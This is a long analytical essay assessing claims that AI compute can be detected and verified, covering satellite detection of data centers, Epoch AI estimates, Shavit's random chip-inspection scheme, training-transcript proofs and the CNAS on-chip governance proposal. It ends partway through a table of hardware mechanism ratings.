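# Is AI Compute as Detectable and Verifiable as Its Advocates Claim?

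## The claim that AI compute is detectable, tested on data centers

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centers. The term excludes graphics cards for home computers. Developers produce a model through a training run, which uses a large body of data to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison for AI chips, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.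 Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Models have tended to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, so the size of a training run gives regulators a rough early sign of what a model may be able to do. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, unless its developer shows otherwise. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some proposed treaties go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce such treaties, lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Rules like these are hard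 to enforce unless someone can detect the compute.

### The claim and its authors' reservations

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that AI compute is detectable. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects and, according to the paper, have four useful properties.

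On this account, compute is *detectable* because frontier training takes thousands of chips, wired together in a large building that draws a great deal of power. One of the paper's examples is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which needs more than 25 megawatts (MW), excluding networking, storage and cooling. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is *quantifiable* because people can count chips and look up their speed. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

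Sastry and colleagues qualify the claim that AI compute is detectable more than people who repeat it usually do. They write that most data centers are probably easy to pick out in satellite images, but some may lie underground or inside other industrial plants, though nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. They add in a footnote that decentralized training, spread over many data centers or run on weaker chips, might undermine detectability. They also point out that finding a data center does not identify the models in it. To identify them, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, and distinguish AI work from the other work that most data centers also do. Their claim about quantity covers only what the hardware could compute. There is no settled standard for measuring how much a particular training run did compute.

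"Detectable" therefore combines four separate questions: where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, and what they compute. Outsiders have some evidence about location and ownership, but the owner is not always the user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data center Colossus 1 and a competitor, Anthropic, as its user, which an observer could not tell from the roof. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a user has only within a wide range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Workload is even harder to determine. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and serving customers on the other, and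 both kinds of work happen in the same sort of building. To learn what a chip has computed, an inspector probably needs access to the chip, as in the random inspections of Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme.

### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million of those chips to an owner. But according to Epoch AI, 20.2 million is the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025, not the number of physical chips. One new chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, so an inspector could not use the figure as a count of devices to check.

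The 15% appears to belong to an earlier date as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compared about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites with a world total of roughly 15 million. Epoch has since looked much harder. According to its *AI data centers*, it had located 26% of the world's AI compute by the end of March 2026 and 44%, at 86 sites, by September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database gives the current figure as 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

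The share Epoch has found tripled in thirteen months of searching, so it reflects the search effort more than how visible the sites are. Epoch looks for the largest sites first and has concentrated on the United States, and much of the missing half may be visible to anyone who looks. Some of the stock is not in any data center, and chips in storage give off no heat to detect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, some 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

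Epoch finds candidate data centers through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. In the images, its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, together with a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They count and measure the fans, then estimate cooling capacity with a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They use the cooling capacity to estimate the power of the computing equipment, and the power to estimate the number of chips. For this last step, they usually infer the chip type from what the owner is thought to have bought recently.

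For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, though, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch expects a typical estimate of computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That is impressive for work based on satellite images, which can also cover sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. But an estimate with an error margin this wide would not reveal that someone had secretly removed a tenth of the chips.

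Ownership looks better covered, at 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but this is an estimate that doesn't trace individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners starts from chip makers' revenue and divides it among buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the 15.7 million, Epoch assigns 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mixture of smaller companies and unknowns. The method still gives a good picture of which companies hold most of the world's compute. Five American firms have over 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

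Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. A cluster that size would nearly match Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data center by computing power, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's current list. The estimates may be too imprecise to support even that ceiling. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, and it corrected an overstatement of about a million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the ceiling itself (*Changelog*, 2026).

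### Where the signals fade

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detecting a data center by satellite at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their direct evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every sampled site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

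Four sites are a very small sample. A program that detected half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would fit a detection limit anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their threshold rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The way buildings get rid of heat supports a limit of about this size more strongly than the sample does.

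| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Usual cooling | What resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | From above, few buildings this small; on the grid, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | Ordinary commercial buildings |

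Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a 10 MW site has to shed 10 MW of heat. At that scale, operators install tall arrays of cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The building itself can be small, around 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100s. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore unusual, and analysts can search for that combination.

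A 1 MW data center doesn't stand out the way a 10 MW one does. Standard 1 MW designs use air-cooled chillers, the same kind of long boxes found on hospitals and mid-size offices. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the cooling equipment still looks ordinary in them, and the flights need permission.

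Cooling equipment is not always visible, even at large sites. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less workable as chips run hotter.

Power draw also becomes less distinctive as data centers get smaller. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings' use rises and falls with the working day. Several proposals, among them Scher and Thiergart's 2025 catalog of verification methods, therefore include monitoring electricity use. A 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but the records don't show whether it is used for AI. A 2023 estimate put between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. At 1 MW, the comparison group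 grows to between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals and refrigerated warehouses. At 100 kW, it numbers in the millions. The method also requires the utility's cooperation, and an operator with its own generators never appears in the records.

Because a site is detected by its heat and electricity use, the limit on what can be hidden is a limit on power, and how much compute fits within it depends on how much power the chips use. Epoch's figures imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and 2.1 at Huawei's site in Horinger. At those rates, a hidden 10-megawatt site could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents of the American hardware but fewer than 5,000 of the Chinese.

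### What fits below the limit

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on how much computing somebody could do beneath it. The following example is the author's own calculation. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40% of that peak. Then 10,000 chips deliver

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and they reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand chips need about 289 days. That site draws around 1 MW and looks from above like a hotel.

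Nine and a half months is slow for a company in a race, but a government that wants to keep a project secret might accept it. The assumptions are also cautious. As far as Epoch can tell, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and at 8 bits an H100 is about twice as fast. At the same utilization, the thousand chips would finish in roughly 146 days. The strictest proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 chips in a shipping container could reach in 289 days under the original assumptions.

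A training run the size of Grok 4's is easier to detect. On the same assumptions, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 chips forty years, or 10,000 chips four years. Finishing within five months would take 100,000 chips and about 100 MW, well within the range that satellites can detect. The claim that compute is detectable is therefore true of training at today's frontier, but not of training at the threshold set in EU law.

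### Hidden sites and talkative people

All of this assumes an operator who is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators do try, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. An operator could generate power on site or build underground. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of underground compressors, but only if someone has already placed them near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are a poor way to form one. Koopmanschap and Barten call their own treatment of concealment under-investigated, and their range is best read as informed judgment.

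Data centers may also be detectable through the people involved and the records they leave. Builders, suppliers, technicians, lenders and neighbors may all talk or leave documents behind. Epoch's experience supports this up to a point. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, and it regularly finds a project's address, owner and backup power in air-quality permits for diesel generators. Companies also boast about their clusters in public.

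But these sources are most useful for large projects in countries that publish permits. Even in the United States, developers often keep their names off the paperwork; Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions a Meta project that went by "Wildcat LLC". A state hiding a military cluster would publish no permit, which leaves whistleblowers and spies, and fewer people know about a smaller site. Human sources probably do lower the limit of detection below 10 MW in some places, but no public evidence shows how far, and a threshold can't rely on an employee coming forward.

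Koopmanschap and Barten suggest another way to reduce the problem, which is for a treaty to track every new chip from the factory onward. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. Such tracking is conceivable because the supply chain is concentrated, but it would not cover chips already sold and would have to withstand smuggling.

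### A limit that moves

Better algorithms and hardware both increase what a small site can do. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same models. If training a model takes 10,000 chips and a month today, a tenfold gain in efficiency would let 1,000 chips do it in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the rate of improvement, which determines how many years a satellite-based regime would remain effective. Hardware is also becoming more efficient. Epoch finds that since 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten, so the leading sites are producing less heat per unit of compute.

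Those same records mean frontier AI development is becoming easier to detect. Epoch expects a single site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. A regulator's job gets easier every year if it cares only about the most capable models of the day, although keeping a fixed, dangerous capability out of reach is becoming harder.

The other trend is training spread over many sites. Sastry and colleagues said in 2024 that this might become viable. By June 2026, Epoch AI had reported that developers had linked several campuses into one training cluster, though rarely and below frontier scale. Distributed training is difficult because chips constantly exchange updates to the model, and links between cities carry far less data than cables inside a hall. Methods that need less bandwidth reduce this difficulty. If they worked without loss, ten sites of 1,000 H100s each could together finish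 the training run in 29 days, as the single large site would, and none would exceed the satellite limit.

Spreading a secret training run across several sites creates more ways for it to be discovered. Some of the telltale traffic that would stay inside a single data center has to travel between sites over outside lines, where an intelligence agency might notice it. Each site also needs its own lease, deliveries and crew, and any crew member could reveal the project.

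## Shavit's 2023 scheme for inspecting chips

A satellite image or a tip from an employee may lead a regulator to a data center, but someone still has to find out what the chips inside have computed. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that inspectors examine a small random sample of chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and the question in the title is how many chips an inspector would have to check to catch a run like that one.

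In the scheme, a Prover that owns chips wants to show a Verifier that it followed a rule on training. They might be a company and its government, or two rival states. Shavit assumes that a dishonest Prover will cheat only if it expects to keep looking honest, so the Verifier needs a good chance of catching each violation but doesn't have to make violations impossible. If a Prover refuses inspection, the Verifier can conclude that it is cheating.

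### How an inspection would work

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, which change with every update. Shavit would have chip makers add firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, to interrupt the chip at random moments and save a copy of those weights, called a weight snapshot. The timing must be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in false weights beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that practically no other data could produce, and stores it on the chip or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The Prover keeps the snapshot itself. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but it ties the Prover to that snapshot.

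A snapshot by itself is a meaningless list of numbers, so the Prover keeps a training transcript of each run, with the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals. For every snapshot on an inspected chip, the Prover has to identify the transcript of the run that produced it. This applies even to small experiments, because the Verifier can't tell whether an unexplained snapshot came from a small run or a large one.

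The Verifier then picks chips at random and sends inspectors to them, or has the Prover bring them to a neutral site. The inspectors compare each chip's serial number with the one they asked for, to confirm that the Prover hasn't secretly sold it. They also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. Shavit insists on physical inspection because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic safeguards, though rarely without leaving marks.

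Next, the two parties check the transcripts on a small cluster that they both trust, with no outside connection. The cluster repeats parts of the training, compares the result with the snapshot, and outputs only whether the Prover passed. The Verifier can use the same cluster to test whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much compute or forbidden data.

The scheme requires a chip registry, since the Verifier can't select a chip for inspection if it isn't listed. Shavit would register chips at the factories and track each one through every resale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometers or below.

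### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips, s, that the Verifier must inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T)

- p is the chance of catching the run that the Verifier wants.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
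- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The fraction H/(aTC) is the share of the Prover's chips that the run needs. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that a chip in the run took at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Their product is the chance that a single random inspection finds evidence. The rest of the formula gives the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss to 1 − p.

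If a Prover has 100,000 H100s, a Verifier needs about 771 inspections a year, or 63 per 30-day monitoring period, for a 90% chance of detecting a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the run needs 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the stock. With one snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from a given monitoring period. One inspection therefore has about a 0.298% chance of detecting the run. (The caption of Shavit's table gives T = 30, but the table's numbers follow from T = 365 and Tₘ = 30.) Detecting Chinchilla's training run among the same 100,000 chips would take about 13,300 inspections a year.

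A Prover gains little by training for longer on fewer chips, because the Verifier then has more chances to select each chip for inspection. Shavit finds that this strategy lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

Several owners could also pool their chips, each contributing too few to stand out. To guard against this, the Verifier would treat the whole world's stock as belonging to one Prover. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. He assumes one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so the scheme would need 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

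The 2026 figures in this table are this report's own calculations, based on the same formula and Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. A count in H100-equivalents is good enough here because the number of inspections depends on the stock's total computing power and hardly at all on the number of devices.

| Stock of chips | Size of run, in FLOP | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
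|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's single owner: 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 1 |
| Shavit's world: 10 million faster chips | about 10²⁵ | 232,000 | 232 |
| 2026: 20.2 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ | 154,000 | 154 |
| 2026: the same | 10²⁶ | 15,400 | 15 |
| 2026: the same | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 3,100 | 3 |

These figures need two adjustments. First, snapshots from the first H FLOP of a run can't prove a violation, because a run that stopped there would have been legal, so Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least 2H. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the Verifier has to set H at half that, which doubles the inspections to about 309,000 a year. Second, Shavit assumes that chips always work at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, a run uses two and a half times as many chips and is easier to find, which reduces the inspections to about 123,000 a year.

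The comparison with the IAEA shows that the staff would be affordable, but little else. Nobody has tested the figure of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, or about four per working day, and it leaves out the people and computers needed to check transcripts. Nuclear inspectors can also interpret their findings more easily, because a laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, whereas a hash can't be interpreted until someone matches it to a transcript.

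### The conditions behind the numbers

A 90% chance of selecting an incriminating chip means a 90% chance of catching the Prover only if several other conditions hold, and Shavit acknowledges that some of them did not hold in 2023.

The scheme needs a nearly complete chip registry. At 40% of peak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about 800 H100s for a year, or one in 25,000 of the 2026 stock. A Prover who keeps that many chips off the list can train on them with no risk from sampling, however many listed chips the Verifier inspects. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40,000 unlisted chips for a year, or one in 500, which is a more realistic standard for a registry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms by readiness and considers a chip registry an engineering task that needs no new science.

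Every relevant chip also has to log snapshots. Shavit warned that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Newer chips are a better starting point, since an H100 can already check that its firmware carries a valid signature. But Ansari says proof-of-training methods, including Shavit's, still lack working prototypes. Until chips ship with logging, each year's sales add to the number of chips that a future scheme would have to replace or ignore.

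AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging, and his guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. Ansari reports that classifiers have since recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool them. No one has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

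A 2026 conference paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, takes the opposite approach. It defines a property, compartmentalization, that running finished models naturally has and that frontier training, according to the paper, cannot have. A data center could then show, without revealing what it is doing, that it isn't training a frontier model.

Shavit's paper is therefore mainly a list of conditions, and he presents it that way, as a high-level design meant to isolate the problems that others would have to solve. It does establish that sampling is not the bottleneck, since a few hundred inspectors could check millions of chips if everything else worked. But the inspector count is not evidence that anyone could verify a training run today.

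### Proving that a transcript is authentic

The hardest condition to meet is having a secure way to tell a true transcript from a false one. If a Prover finds a forgery that passes the test, extra inspections don't help, because the same forgery will probably work for every chip.

Repeating the whole run and comparing the results would take as much compute as the original. An honest Prover could also fail this test, because small numerical differences between chips make two repetitions of the same run diverge. Short segments of a run are easier to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training, relies on a few updates from a fixed starting point, with fixed data, giving the same result apart from rounding.

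Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this idea in 2021 for *proof of learning*, a method for settling who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals. The checker picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and confirms that the result is close to the later checkpoint. Other researchers later found ways to fool the original version.

Shavit needs something stronger, which he calls *proof of training transcript*, because his Prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide it, whereas someone who falsely claims another person's model doesn't know how it was trained and wants to spend less than the training cost. In his terms, a good protocol is J-efficient for a small J, meaning that the check takes at most J computing time, and F-hard for a very large F, meaning that no method that takes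 less than F computing time can reliably produce a false transcript that passes.

Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work but suggested some partial defenses. The Prover could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. The Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) presented the first practical tools the same year in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their main test relies on a model doing unusually well on data it has just seen, an advantage that fades as training goes on. If a transcript is accurate, each checkpoint should show the largest advantage on the data that the Prover says came just before it. They also derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing a single bit would shuffle everything.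 Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute used in the original run.

The tests caught every practical attack then published against proof of learning, but Choi and colleagues call them heuristics without a guarantee. The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the Verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a segment of the training can reveal such data, though small additions may still go undetected. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (the individual weights), and 8.8 billion tokens of text. Training at that scale takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which is less than a millionth of the EU's threshold.

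The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, links the records into a signed chain, and repeats a random 1% of the updates as a check. In tests it caught nearly all data tampering large enough to matter, including additions that the memory test of Choi and colleagues misses. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters and ran on two chips. Recording slowed training by up to 19%, and Shavit had warned that Provers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

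Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's results. It assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter a small program on the trainer's own machine. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but it is harder to justify when the trainer is a state. *OVIG* (2026), which also checks training by repeating intervals of it, does not cover attacks on the optimizer's internal state, the running record that guides each update.

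Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, could remove the need for such trust, but they are extremely expensive. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a cheaper design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer would commit to its data, architecture and starting weights, devices would watch the traffic between machines, and the trainer would prove only the steps an auditor picked at random. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away.

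Those are projections for a system nobody has built, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time. They acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier. The protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the trainer can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet. Research on transcripts has made most progress on a kind of training that contributes a shrinking share of the best models' capabilities.

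Forecasts of when the methods will be ready differ. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that proof of training transcript is one to three years away and on-chip logging one to five. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. The two views are partly compatible because agreements differ in how much a Verifier needs to know.

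### Relying on more than one mechanism

Shavit's scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to beat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the Verifier's job into four parts. For these, Shavit relies on transcripts to check that the Prover's reports are accurate, tests on the shared cluster to check that the reported work obeys the rules, snapshots to check that known data centers do no unreported work, and the registry to check that no hidden data centers exist.

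Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four parts alone. One uses security features inside the chips, as Shavit does. Two use devices outside the chips: taps that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. A Prover would have to simultaneously defeat every layer in use.

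The layers are not fully independent. The sensor layer, for instance, involves repeating parts of the reported work, and Baker and colleagues list detecting forged reports there as an open problem. Shavit left much the same problem unsolved, so a good forgery might defeat two layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

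Some of that research tries to avoid relying on trusted chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system of network taps and random audits that engineers could add to existing data centers. Cankaya also points out that a failed check may have an innocent cause, such as a software fault. Detection deters much less if Provers can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if Verifiers treat every malfunction as cheating.

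The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well these layers would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. All six layers are meant for clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and might not cover the 1,000-chip site that could reach the EU's threshold in under ten months.

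## The CNAS proposal for controls built into chips

Shavit's chips would keep records for inspectors to examine later. A more ambitious idea is for the chip itself to enforce the rules and report on its work to a distant regulator. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the features this would require *on-chip governance mechanisms*. They are built into the chip or hardware attached to it, and they report on or limit the chip's use.

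The proposal's most immediate purpose was export control. CNAS argued that export controls have to be broad to work, that broad controls hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries, and that smugglers were evading them anyway. If sellers could limit what a chip does after the sale, the government could allow more exports and restrict only particular users or uses. The same features might later help countries verify a treaty.

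### The security module, the license and the signed report

CNAS would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module would also check that the chip has a current *operating license*, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The firmware check would force owners to install security fixes. Otherwise, an owner who wanted to break the rules could keep an old version with a known flaw.

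The module would also support *remote attestation*, in which a device signs a cryptographic statement about the software it is running. The H100 already has a basic version. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and once the chip has checked its firmware, it issues a report that another processor verifies. Proving facts about a computation also requires a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. A developer could train a model inside one and have the chip sign a statement that the run used, say, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator would learn nothing else about the model. Unlike Shavit's scheme, this wouldn't require anyone to check a training transcript, but the regulator would have to trust the chip.

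### One exported chip

Suppose an American company sells an AI chip to a data center in Malaysia, with an operating license that lasts, say, 90 days. Before the license runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has no reason to refuse, it signs a new license containing that number. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and runs for another 90 days. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license. This renewal process follows a circuit design by the researcher James Petrie, which Ansari reviews.

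Suppose the data center resells the chip to a company in China and American officials find out. The manufacturer refuses the next renewal, and the chip stops when its current license expires. CNAS proposes the same response when an owner refuses a legally required check. A chip with a new license can still run for the full 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, a thousand H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, almost a third of the EU's threshold. Shorter licenses would stop resold chips sooner, but a failure in the renewal system would then be more likely to stop honest owners' chips too.

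The license doesn't reveal the resale either, because the manufacturer would keep renewing it until somebody noticed that the chip had moved. CNAS therefore requires that someone track who owns each data center chip and that inspectors visit where necessary. An inspector in Malaysia would check that the chip is there and look for damage to its *tamper-evident* housing, which shows marks after any interference, successful or not. The CNAS proposal might need fewer inspections than Shavit's, but it needs much the same chip registry.

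### Already deployed, but not against this adversary

CNAS makes two claims about readiness, and quoting one without the other is misleading. The first is that companies have already widely deployed much of the required functionality, including on the most advanced AI chips. For example, iPhones block unauthorized apps, Google remotely checks that its data center chips haven't been compromised, and many online games use a security chip to stop cheating. The second claim is that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them in adversarial settings such as export control.

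Both claims are true, because a mechanism's strength depends on who attacks it. Google wants its own checks to work. A gamer gains little by defeating an anti-cheating chip and probably has no laboratory. The owner of a smuggled AI chip may have a state's resources and as much time with the hardware as they need. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for customers who share cloud machines. Ansari cites a RAND report that found these protections don't secure the chip's operation against physical attack. Researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in the secure environments of widely used processors.

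How much hardening a chip needs depends on its setting, and CNAS distinguishes three. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, such as a domestic company reporting its training runs, the owner mostly intends to comply, and signed firmware with today's commercial protections may be enough. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, the owner will cheat only if it expects not to get caught, so tamper-evident hardware works if inspectors can visit. In an *openly adversarial* setting, the owner doesn't care about getting caught or won't let inspectors in, so evidence of tampering is useless and the chip has to be tamper-proof.

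Export control, which CNAS considers an especially promising early use, involves two of these settings. The Malaysian buyer has a business to protect and may fear an inspection, but once the chip is in China, its new owner has no inspection to fear. An operating license that depends on tamper-evident hardware could therefore deter the resale but fail to stop the chip from being used afterwards.

CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It suggested working in stages, starting with firmware updates that add a simple license to exported chips, then tamper-evident hardware, then tamper-proof designs in later generations. Ansari, citing Aarne and colleagues, adds another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. By these estimates, if firms had started in January 2024, they would have reached useful coverage between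 mid-2029 and the start of 2032.

### What Ansari found in 2026

Most of that work was still ahead in April 2026, when Ansari published his ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms. These are the ones closest to the CNAS proposal:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What a regulator would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Knowledge of whether a chip is in place and intact |
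| Location check by software | Near-term | A rough position |
| Remote attestation | Near-term using commercial features; needs R&D to withstand a state | Knowledge of what software a chip is running |
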